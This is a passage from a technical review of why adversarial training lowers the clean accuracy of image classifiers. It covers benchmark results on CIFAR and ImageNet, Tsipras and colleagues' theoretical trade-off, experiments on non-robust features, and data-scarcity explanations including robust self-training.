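| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | −20.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 42.25% | −21.0 |
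| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | −13.6 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | −12.2 |
| ImageNet | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | −7.1 |

The newer models cut the gap to the record by roughly two to seven points, and on CIFAR-100 the ViT-L/2 scores 1.7 points higher than the standard WideResNet-28-10. This doesn't show that robust training no longer lowers clean accuracy, because the ViT-L/2 has 302 million weights to the WideResNet's 36 million and was also trained on the generated images. Wu and colleagues compare their model only with other robust ones. Measuring how much clean accuracy it loses would require training the same transformer on the same images without attacks.

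Independent checks of these accuracies are rare. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the published results for four robust ImageNet networks on a sample of 1,000 images. The best of them, a Swin-L without MeanSparse, scored 79.7% on natural images and 62.3% under AutoAttack. At this sample size, the accuracy on natural images has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is consistent with the 78.9% that Wang and colleagues list for a Swin-L of this kind.

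### More classes and larger budgets

In Bunzel's exact matches, the average gap in clean accuracy is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, with the same budget and image size. The two averages cover different models, but the gap is also larger on CIFAR-100 for WideResNet-28-10, which one team trained on both datasets with generated images. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 92.44%, 3.6 points below the standard version's 96.0%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 72.58%, 8.2 points below the standard version's 80.75%, even though the team used more generated images there.

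The likely reason is that a longer list of labels includes more classes that look alike. CIFAR-100, for example, has separate classes for maples and oaks, which are harder to tell apart than the cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. The trees differ in fine details, which an attacker can change within the perturbation budget. A network that must ignore those details will also confuse more natural images. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, which may add to the accuracy loss.

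Robust training raises the natural error of WideResNet-28-10 from 4.0% to 7.6% on CIFAR-10, nearly doubling it, and from 19.3% to 27.4% on CIFAR-100, an increase of about 40%. The loss is therefore larger on CIFAR-100 in percentage points but smaller in proportion to the original error. Part of the larger gap in points reflects a harder task, on which any disturbance causes more errors. The number of classes alone does not explain the size of the gap. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 but a smaller gap between standard and robust models of the same design, with half the perturbation budget, larger images and more than twice as many training images per class.

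A larger budget widens the gap on any one dataset. Wu and colleagues list two versions of a WideResNet-70-16 that another team trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images, one for each of the two usual budgets. The version trained with the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 scores 95.54% on natural images, and the version trained with the stronger ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 scores 93.25%. The hand-gesture network of Lechner and colleagues lost 26.5 points with a budget of only 2 steps. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained with budgets 10% and 20% larger than the one in the test, expecting to gain robustness and lose clean accuracy, but robustness improved only marginally.

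When the perturbation budget is large enough, adversarial training can no longer make the network robust. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network with multi-step adversarial training at four budgets. It falls from 46.95% at 8/255 to 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% a classifier would score by always predicting the same class.

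A simple model by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, shows how the budget can have this effect. Each input has 52 features, and the task is to choose between two equally common classes. A feature of strength $\theta_i$ averages $+\theta_i$ in one class and $-\theta_i$ in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Four features have strength 1 and the other 48 have strength 0.5. The best standard classifier weights each feature by its strength, and its error on natural inputs is

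$$\Phi\big(-\sqrt{4\cdot 1^2 + 48\cdot 0.5^2}\big) = \Phi(-4) \approx 0.003\%,$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

An attacker with budget ε can shift every feature by ε towards the other class. The best robust classifier therefore weights each feature by its strength minus ε, and ignores any feature weaker than ε. Its natural error rises to about 0.03% at ε = 0.4. From ε = 0.5 upwards, it uses only the four strong features and ignores the 48 weak ones, so the error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Each weak feature was a poor predictor, but together they were very informative, and the classifier loses that information on natural inputs as well as attacked ones. Real images have features of many strengths, so a robust classifier would drop them gradually as ε rises.

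### Which classes lose the most

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* reports the average and worst-class errors of several robust networks, here for one set of experiments from that 2020 paper:

| Training method | Natural error, average | Natural error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 8.1% | 16.8% | 46.7% | 71.2% |
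| TRADES, low weight on robustness | 8.0% | 19.6% | 48.1% | 73.3% |
| TRADES, high weight on robustness | 10.6% | 23.1% | 42.7% | 70.6% |

With PGD training, the worst class has about twice the average error on natural images. The two TRADES rows show that training for more robustness raises natural error by 2.6 points on average and 3.5 in the worst class, while it lowers robust error by 5.4 points on average but only 2.7 in the worst class. The worst class may not be the same class in every column.

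Standard networks also do better on some classes than on others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found such differences across datasets, network designs and training settings, and adversarial training seemed to increase them. Part of the cause is that networks confuse classes that look alike, which fits the explanation above for the larger losses on CIFAR-100. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) found that larger training budgets widen the differences between classes in robust accuracy. This finding bears more directly on robustness than on clean accuracy.

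Robustness can also reduce accuracy much more on rare classes than on common ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images in every class, but in a product some classes often appear far more than others. In their model, Hu and colleagues make one class about 7.4 times as common as the other and set ε to 0.75. The standard classifier has an error below 0.1% on both classes. The best robust classifier keeps its error below 0.1% on the common class but mislabels half of the rare class. It subtracts ε from the strength of every feature, so it relies more on how common each class is and assigns doubtful inputs to the common class. Its overall clean accuracy is still about 94%, which doesn't reveal the failure on the rare class.

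Attempts to even out errors across classes have had mixed results. *To be Robust or to be Fair* tested a method that adjusts both the weight and the safety margin of each class during training. Compared with PGD training, the method cut the worst-class error from 16.8% to 13.2% on natural images and from 71.2% to 63.1% under attack, while raising average errors by at most 0.3 points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that adjusting only the weights lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) still treats the differences between classes as an open problem.

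## The view that the task itself forces the conflict

The trade-off might remain even with unlimited training images, unlimited computing power and a perfect training method. If an attacker can reverse some of the patterns that identify a class, a robust classifier has to ignore those patterns and loses the accuracy they contributed on natural images. Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in 2018, when they invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly and proved that no classifier can be both robust and very accurate on it.

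### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Each input in the task has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The first feature equals the label with probability $p$. Each of the others follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other.

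Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, while the mean stays at $0.03y$. The average then has the wrong sign only when the noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses this sign has a clean accuracy of $\Phi(3)$, or about 99.9%.

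Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$. This is much smaller than the noise in each weak feature and too small to change the sign of $x_1$. If the attacker subtracts $0.06y$ from every weak feature, the expected value of their average moves from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier's accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or about 0.1%.

Adding $x_1$ to the average does not make the classifier robust. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on natural inputs, weights each feature by how informative it is. Its accuracy is about 99.95% on natural inputs but only about 0.6% under the same attack, because the weak features together outweigh $x_1$. The classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is still 95% accurate under attack, but its accuracy on natural inputs is almost five points lower than the Bayes classifier's. More training data would not change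 these figures, since they assume full knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that training leads to these two outcomes, at least for the soft-margin support vector machine, a common linear classifier. If the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$) and $p$ is at most 0.975, standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts all the weight on $x_1$, so clean and robust accuracy both equal $p$.

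They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. (The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier must contain a mistake. They are 70.05% on natural digits and 74.65% under attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.)

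### A limit for every classifier

The main theorem covers all possible ways of combining the features. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
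| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof needs only one attack, in which the attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature and leaves $x_1$ alone. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked input with label +1 and $x_1 = +1$ therefore has weak features typical of −1. A natural input with label −1 and a wrong first feature has the same combination. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so whenever it is right in one it is wrong in the other.

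A classifier with high clean accuracy must correctly classify the 5% of natural inputs whose first feature is wrong. The same answers are errors on the 95% of attacked inputs whose first feature is right. The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

To put this in symbols, let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on natural inputs whose first feature matches the label, and $B$ its error rate on the rest. Its clean error is $pA + (1-p)B$, which is at most $\delta$. The attack swaps the two groups and turns errors into correct answers, so accuracy under attack is $pB + (1-p)A$. Since $p$ is at least one half,

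$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B + pA\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Classifiers can come very close to this limit. One that tosses a coin for each input, using $x_1$ on heads and the average on tails, has 97.4% clean and 47.6% robust accuracy. The limit on robust accuracy at that clean accuracy is 48.8%. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 79.57% clean and 41.93% robust accuracy. When half of each training batch were natural images, clean accuracy rose to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. Standard training gave 92.20% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

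The theorem's proof does not assume that the classifier is linear. Some later papers still describe the theorem as a result about linear classifiers, perhaps because the averaging classifier and the support vector machines are linear. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, correctly describe it as covering any classifier, though they reject the broader conclusion that Tsipras and colleagues drew.

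A more flexible model can escape a limit that applies only to linear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that linear classifiers cannot reach certain combinations of accuracy and robustness on some tasks. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) gives a task on which only linear classifiers are limited in this way. Each of its many features equals the label with probability 0.51 and the opposite label otherwise. Averaging them gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but an attack with a budget of 0.5 can push the average well past zero, and every other linear classifier is vulnerable too. A non-linear classifier can undo the attack by rounding each feature back to +1 or −1 before taking a majority vote. Rounding fails on the task of Tsipras and colleagues because the weak features can take any value, and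 the attack shifts them to values that the other label would produce naturally.

### The striped interval and smoothness

Zhang and colleagues built an even simpler case, the line described earlier on which the correct label switches every ε. The Bayes classifier has 0% natural error and 100% robust error on this line, while a classifier that always gives the same label has 50% of each.

No classifier can bring the robust error below 50%. With ε = 0.1, the points between 0 and 1 fall into ten stripes, labelled −1 and +1 in turn. Each point in a −1 stripe has a partner exactly 0.1 to its right, in a +1 stripe. The attacker can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier's single answer is wrong for one of them. A classifier could follow the stripes on part of the line and give a constant answer on the rest, but each percentage point of natural error this removes adds about one percentage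 point of robust error.

The Bayes classifier is vulnerable in this example because its answer changes so often. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, turned this into a general condition, again assuming unlimited data. For any classifier,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} \;\ge\; \Pr\big[\text{some } X' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } X \text{ gets a different answer}\big]$$

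If every classifier with near-minimal natural error has a large share of inputs close to a point where its answer changes, robustness must reduce accuracy. For classification, this already follows from splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. Bahmani mainly adds a version for regression and for losses such as cross-entropy, in which the right-hand side measures how sharply the model's output varies within the perturbation budget.

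Bahmani doesn't establish that photographs meet this condition. He also warns against generalising from analyses of invented tasks, most of which have a very simple best predictor. Tsipras and colleagues' task is an example, since its Bayes classifier is linear.

Small changes to such a task can remove the conflict. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) considers two classes with normally distributed features and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. One classifier minimises both natural and robust error when the classes are equally common, but no classifier does when one class is more common. These theorems prove that a task can force the trade-off, but each task has to be examined separately, and nobody can write down the distribution of photographs.

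### Whether the attack changes the correct answer

In the striped interval, the attacker moves points to where the other label is correct, so even a correct prediction on the new point counts toward the robust error.

The same thing happens in Tsipras and colleagues' task, though it is harder to see. Suppose the label and $x_1$ are both +1 and the attacker has moved the average of the weak features to −0.03. Among natural inputs with that $x_1$ and that average, the odds are more than three million to one that the label is −1. Anyone who knew the distribution but didn't know about the attack would be right to answer −1.

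Researchers choose perturbation budgets for photographs so that the correct label stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel value has moved by a few steps. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) base their objection on this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. If people cannot perceive the changes, they argue, then a person is already both accurate and robust, so the task cannot force a choice between the two. Yang and colleagues add that differently labelled images in common datasets are too far apart for an attacker to turn one into the other. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees that conflicts like the one in the invented task do not cause the trade-off seen in practice.

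Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the point about people and gave two replies. The first is that people make more mistakes than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. A person would then resemble the classifier that uses $x_1$ alone, with good robustness and clean accuracy below the maximum. This is possible, but people also make mistakes because they are tired or don't know the names of dog breeds, so their lower scores are weak evidence about which features they ignore.

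The other reply is that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features. Robust training takes those features away, so accuracy falls. This is a sound explanation of the loss, but accepting it means giving up most of the original claim. If the remaining features were enough for a perfect classifier, the loss would come from networks failing to use them rather than from the task.

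### Experiments on non-robust features

Both replies assume that photographs contain patterns that predict the label, that people ignore and that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that such patterns exist. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

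$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The weak features in the invented task are examples because their average product with the label is 0.03 on natural inputs and −0.03 under attack.

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They then took a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave this new image the label of the training image. Any feature that the robust network did not use should still come from the random starting image, so it should no longer predict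 the label.

They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test set. As a control, they built a second dataset from the activations of a standard network. Budgets are in the ℓ2 norm:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
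| Rebuilt from robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust network gave the new network substantial robustness without exposing it to attacks during training. The control had almost no robustness, so the rebuilding process alone cannot explain the result. However, at ε = 0.5, the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was more than five points lower. Starting the rebuilding from random noise instead of a random image gave 84.10% clean and 29.40% robust accuracy.

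The other experiment instead left non-robust features as the only correct guide to the label. The team altered each training image, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. An image labelled "deer" may still look like a cat, because the only evidence for "deer" is a change too small to notice.

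A new network trained on these pictures scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the researchers always moved the label to the next class in the list, so that every cat was labeled "deer". The visible features then consistently matched the wrong label, and a network that learned to classify cat shapes as deer would fail on normal photographs, but the network trained on this version still scored 43.7%.

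The team also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and got 87.9% and 64.4% for the two versions. These scores are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the roughly 200 original classes in that dataset. Unless the team rebalanced the test set, always answering "dog" would score about 58%.

One possible flaw is that the alterations add a little robust evidence for the target class to the picture. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that such leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. Leakage is unlikely to explain the 43.7% accuracy in the other version, where much stronger visible evidence points to the wrong class.

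Non-robust features also help to explain why an attack computed for one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with shifted labels. Attacks on the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures, as one would expect if the networks relied on the same brittle patterns. But not every adversarial image depends on these patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photographs.

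The experiments are strong evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features and that standard networks use them, but they don't show whether those features are necessary for accuracy. In the invented task, the weak features carry information that $x_1$ lacks, so nothing can replace them. In a photograph of an animal, a brittle texture might only repeat information that the animal's shape already provides. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional task in which ordinary training produces a non-robust classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

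### Natural images that mislead the standard network

A robust network gets some natural images right that a comparable standard network gets wrong, which would rarely happen if non-robust features only ever helped on natural images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted such images among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, using a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one (ℓ2 budget of 1). Both networks were right on 66.14% of images and both were wrong on 19.57%. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 images (10.00%), and only the robust network was right on 2,140 (4.28%). The 5.7-point gap in clean accuracy is the difference between those two figures.

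| Training budget (ℓ2) | Only standard network right | Only robust network right | Clean-accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.61% | 4.63% | −3.0 |
| 1 | 10.00% | 4.28% | −5.7 |
| 3 | 16.93% | 3.61% | −13.3 |

A larger budget more than doubles the losses but reduces the gains only slightly.

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues argue that fine detail in the 2,140 images actively misleads the standard network, and they call this detail a natural jammer. To test this, they blurred the images by removing high-frequency content, the part of an image that varies over a few pixels. The standard network had misclassified all of these images, but after moderate blurring it classified 31.8% of them correctly. On images that both networks had classified correctly, the same blurring lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. On images that only the standard network had classified correctly, stronger blurring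 lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%.

The misleading detail rarely works outside its original image. Transplanting it onto other images produced the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Trimming 2% from the edges of every image and resizing it removed 738 images from the group of 2,140 and added 873 others.

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues present their finding as a challenge to the view that non-robust features help standard networks. The finding corrects a loose reading of that view, but it's compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature to help only on average. Even in the invented task, with the figures above, the average of the weak features is wrong and $x_1$ is right on about 0.13% of inputs. The reverse is true on about 5%, nearly 40 times as many. On ImageNet the ratio is 2.3 to one, so the invented task greatly understates how often a robust network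 does better.

Some of the 2,140 images are probably just borderline. Any two networks disagree on borderline images, and a small crop or blur can change how a network classifies them. The large turnover after a 2% crop fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea of jammers.

The most important result for the wider argument may be that the groups overlap little between network designs. Of the images that count as jammed for at least one of two designs, typically fewer than 15% count as jammed for both. If the photographs themselves determined which ones mislead a standard network, different networks should be misled by mostly the same images.

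### Whether robust networks see as people do

Tsipras and colleagues also inferred from their view that a network that learns to ignore small pixel changes, as people do, should come to rely on the features that people use. As evidence, they showed that plots of which pixels most affected the loss traced edges and outlines for robust networks but looked like noise for standard ones. They also showed that large attacks on robust networks produced pictures that often looked like the target class.

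Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet networks, a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, against human judgement. For each of the six possible pairs of networks, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one network confidently chose one class, such as "lion", and the other confidently chose another, such as "race car". This produced 1,008 images. Sixty participants each chose between the two classes for 168 images, so every image received ten judgements.

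On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network agreed with the participants about half the time, from 48.6% for ViT-B to 51.3% for ResNet-101. An individual's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply unrecognisable.

The experiment's design fixes the networks' average score at 50%, because the two networks in a pair always assign opposite classes and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. One network could have scored well only if the networks paired with it had scored badly. A network close to human judgement would have scored about 86%, so the result rules out that any of the four is close, but it cannot measure how far robust networks in general are from people.

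A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the more robust networks did not agree with participants more often than the less robust ones.

Reznik and colleagues compared only robust networks, so their study does not show whether robust networks are closer to people than standard ones. They cite earlier work on smaller images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard network classified an image differently. The generated images are also far outside the perturbation budget around any photograph, where adversarial training does not directly constrain a network's output.

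Robust training may therefore bring a network closer to human vision, but large differences remain. This weakens the argument that robust networks lose accuracy because they keep only the features people use. They evidently miss some of what people see in an image, and using that information might recover part of the lost accuracy.

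## The view that too few training examples cause the conflict

A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist for photographs even if training doesn't find it. On this view, a few thousand pictures per class are enough to learn patterns that work on natural images but too few to learn patterns that also withstand attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that fits this view. A large network was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack. On test images its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one, so its robustness on the training images mostly failed to carry over to new ones.

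### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the same failure occurs in a very simple task. Each input has $d$ features and a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector $\theta^\star$ holds the average of each feature for the label +1, and the averages for −1 have the opposite signs. Its length is $\sqrt d$, so a typical feature averages about +1 or −1. The noise σ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, which makes any single feature a poor predictor of the label.

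A simple learning method multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get a weight for each of the $d$ features. With a single training example, the resulting classifier has 99% clean accuracy. To be equally accurate under an ℓ∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. No other method can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any method is about one half.

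Suppose there are 10,000 features with averages of exactly +1 or −1, σ is 5 and ε is 0.5. The averaging method then gives:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 99.6% |

With one example, each weight is the true average plus noise five times as large. On a natural input, the errors in the weights mostly cancel. An attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the noise raises the average absolute weight from 1 to about 4. The attack can therefore shift the score by about 20,000, while the correct label contributes about 10,000. With ten examples, the average absolute weight falls to 1.5, and the attack can shift the score by only about 7,500.

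The limit for all methods has a different proof. Suppose $\theta^\star$ is drawn at random, so the training examples are the only information about it. With few examples, the best estimate of each feature's average is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract these estimates from inputs labelled +1 and add them to inputs labelled −1. Given only the training data, the best estimate of each class's centre is then zero, and no method can tell the classes apart.

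How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the task. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when the guarantee has to hold for every possible data distribution. This is consistent with the Gaussian result. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, the hardest distributions need about $d$ examples even without an attacker. The Gaussian task has a gap because it is unusually easy without an attacker. It needs one example in that case and about $\sqrt d$ with an attacker, both well within the guarantee.

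In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) describe a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but a robust one, although it exists, takes exponentially many examples to learn. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance.

Some tasks need no extra examples for robustness. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding undoes the attack, as in the majority-vote task described earlier, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is then enough for robustness too. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples their networks needed on MNIST, a dataset of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with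 far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### A correct extra example that raises the error

All of this concerns robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, one classifier in the Gaussian task can be both accurate and robust. The theorem can explain why a network trained on 50,000 images is not very robust, but not why adversarial training tripled ResNet-18's mistakes on natural images. Explaining that increase requires a reason why training for robustness lowers accuracy on natural images when data are scarce.

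Raghunathan and colleagues found a case in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of three features with true weights (1, 0, 1), and the labels contain no noise. The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose label is 1. It determines the third weight but gives no information about the first two.

Many sets of weights fit this example. Minimum-norm fitting picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong by 1 and the others are right. If the features are uncorrelated and centred on zero, the average squared error on new inputs is the sum of each weight's squared error times the variance of its feature. With variances of 1 and 10 for the first two features, the standard error is

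$$1\cdot(1-0)^2 + 10\cdot(0-0)^2 = 1.$$

Now suppose an attacker may shift any input by (1, 1, −1). The correct output stays the same, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Robust training adds the shifted copy of the training example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct label of 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is (0.5, 0.5). The prediction no longer changes under the attacker's shift, so the model has become robust. But its standard error is now

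$$1\cdot(1-0.5)^2 + 10\cdot(0-0.5)^2 = 2.75.$$

The extra example brought the first weight closer to its true value. It also moved the second weight away from its default value, which was correct, and the second feature varies much more than the first. Minimum-norm fitting divides the credit equally between the two features because it minimizes only the size of the weights, without accounting for how much each one affects predictions on real inputs.

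For true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with a positive sum, and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the extra example raises the standard error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

With true weights of 1 and 0, the second variance must therefore be more than three times the first. If both variances were 1, the extra example would cut the error from 1 to 0.5.

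Raghunathan and colleagues also proved a version for any number of features and extra examples. Take the part of the true weights that the original data do not reveal, and split it into $v$, which the extra examples reveal, and $w$, which is still missing. Then, with Σ for the covariance matrix of the features,

$$\text{old error} - \text{new error} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term, which is never negative, is the benefit of the new information. The second can be negative because learning one direction may increase the error in another. In the example, $v$ is (0.5, 0.5) and $w$ is (0.5, −0.5), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75.

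If the training data cover every direction, $w$ is zero and the extra examples can't do harm. In the example, one more suitable input would be enough. The error also can't rise if all the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, however few examples there are. The harm therefore comes from both a shortage of data and a fitting rule that chooses badly in the directions the data don't cover.

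*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, illustrates the problem with a curve-fitting example. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase. Standard training on 40 examples fits a straight line, which is almost right at the whole numbers. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each training point, and the resulting curve is inaccurate where the data are sparse. With 25,000 examples, the robust curve is more accurate than the standard one. If the staircase has no slope, the robust function is also the simplest one, and robust training helps at every sample size when the labels are noisy.

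### Robust self-training

If data are the problem, more data should be the cure, and the extra data may not need labels. Robust self-training uses unlabelled inputs in three steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use that model to label a large number of unlabelled inputs. Some of these labels will be wrong.
3. Train a robust model on both sets. Its loss penalises wrong answers on natural inputs and answers that change under attack.

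In the regression example, the new model must fit the training example and must not change its prediction under the attacker's shift. Among the weights that meet both conditions, self-training picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. Self-training compares predictions instead of weights, so a change in the second weight now counts ten times as much as the same change in the first. The first weight becomes 10/11 and the second 1/11, which gives a standard error of 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1 for standard training and 2.75 for plain robust training.

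Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for any linear regression without label noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, self-training never gives a higher standard error than the standard model used for labelling. The robust error also equals the standard error. The true weights meet all the training conditions, so they lie in the flat set of weights that training may choose from. Self-training moves the standard model to the nearest point in that set, which can't take it further from any point in the set, including the true weights.

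Unlabelled data also close the gap in the Gaussian task. One labelled example gives an accurate standard classifier, which can label the other inputs for the averaging method. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that this takes the same number of examples as fully labelled training, up to a constant factor. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a version of the task in which self-training achieves high robust accuracy, although with the labelled examples alone no method could do much better than guessing. A bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) may explain why so few labels are needed. It splits robust error into ordinary error and a term that training can reduce without labels, because checking whether an attack changes a classifier's answer doesn't require knowing the right answer.

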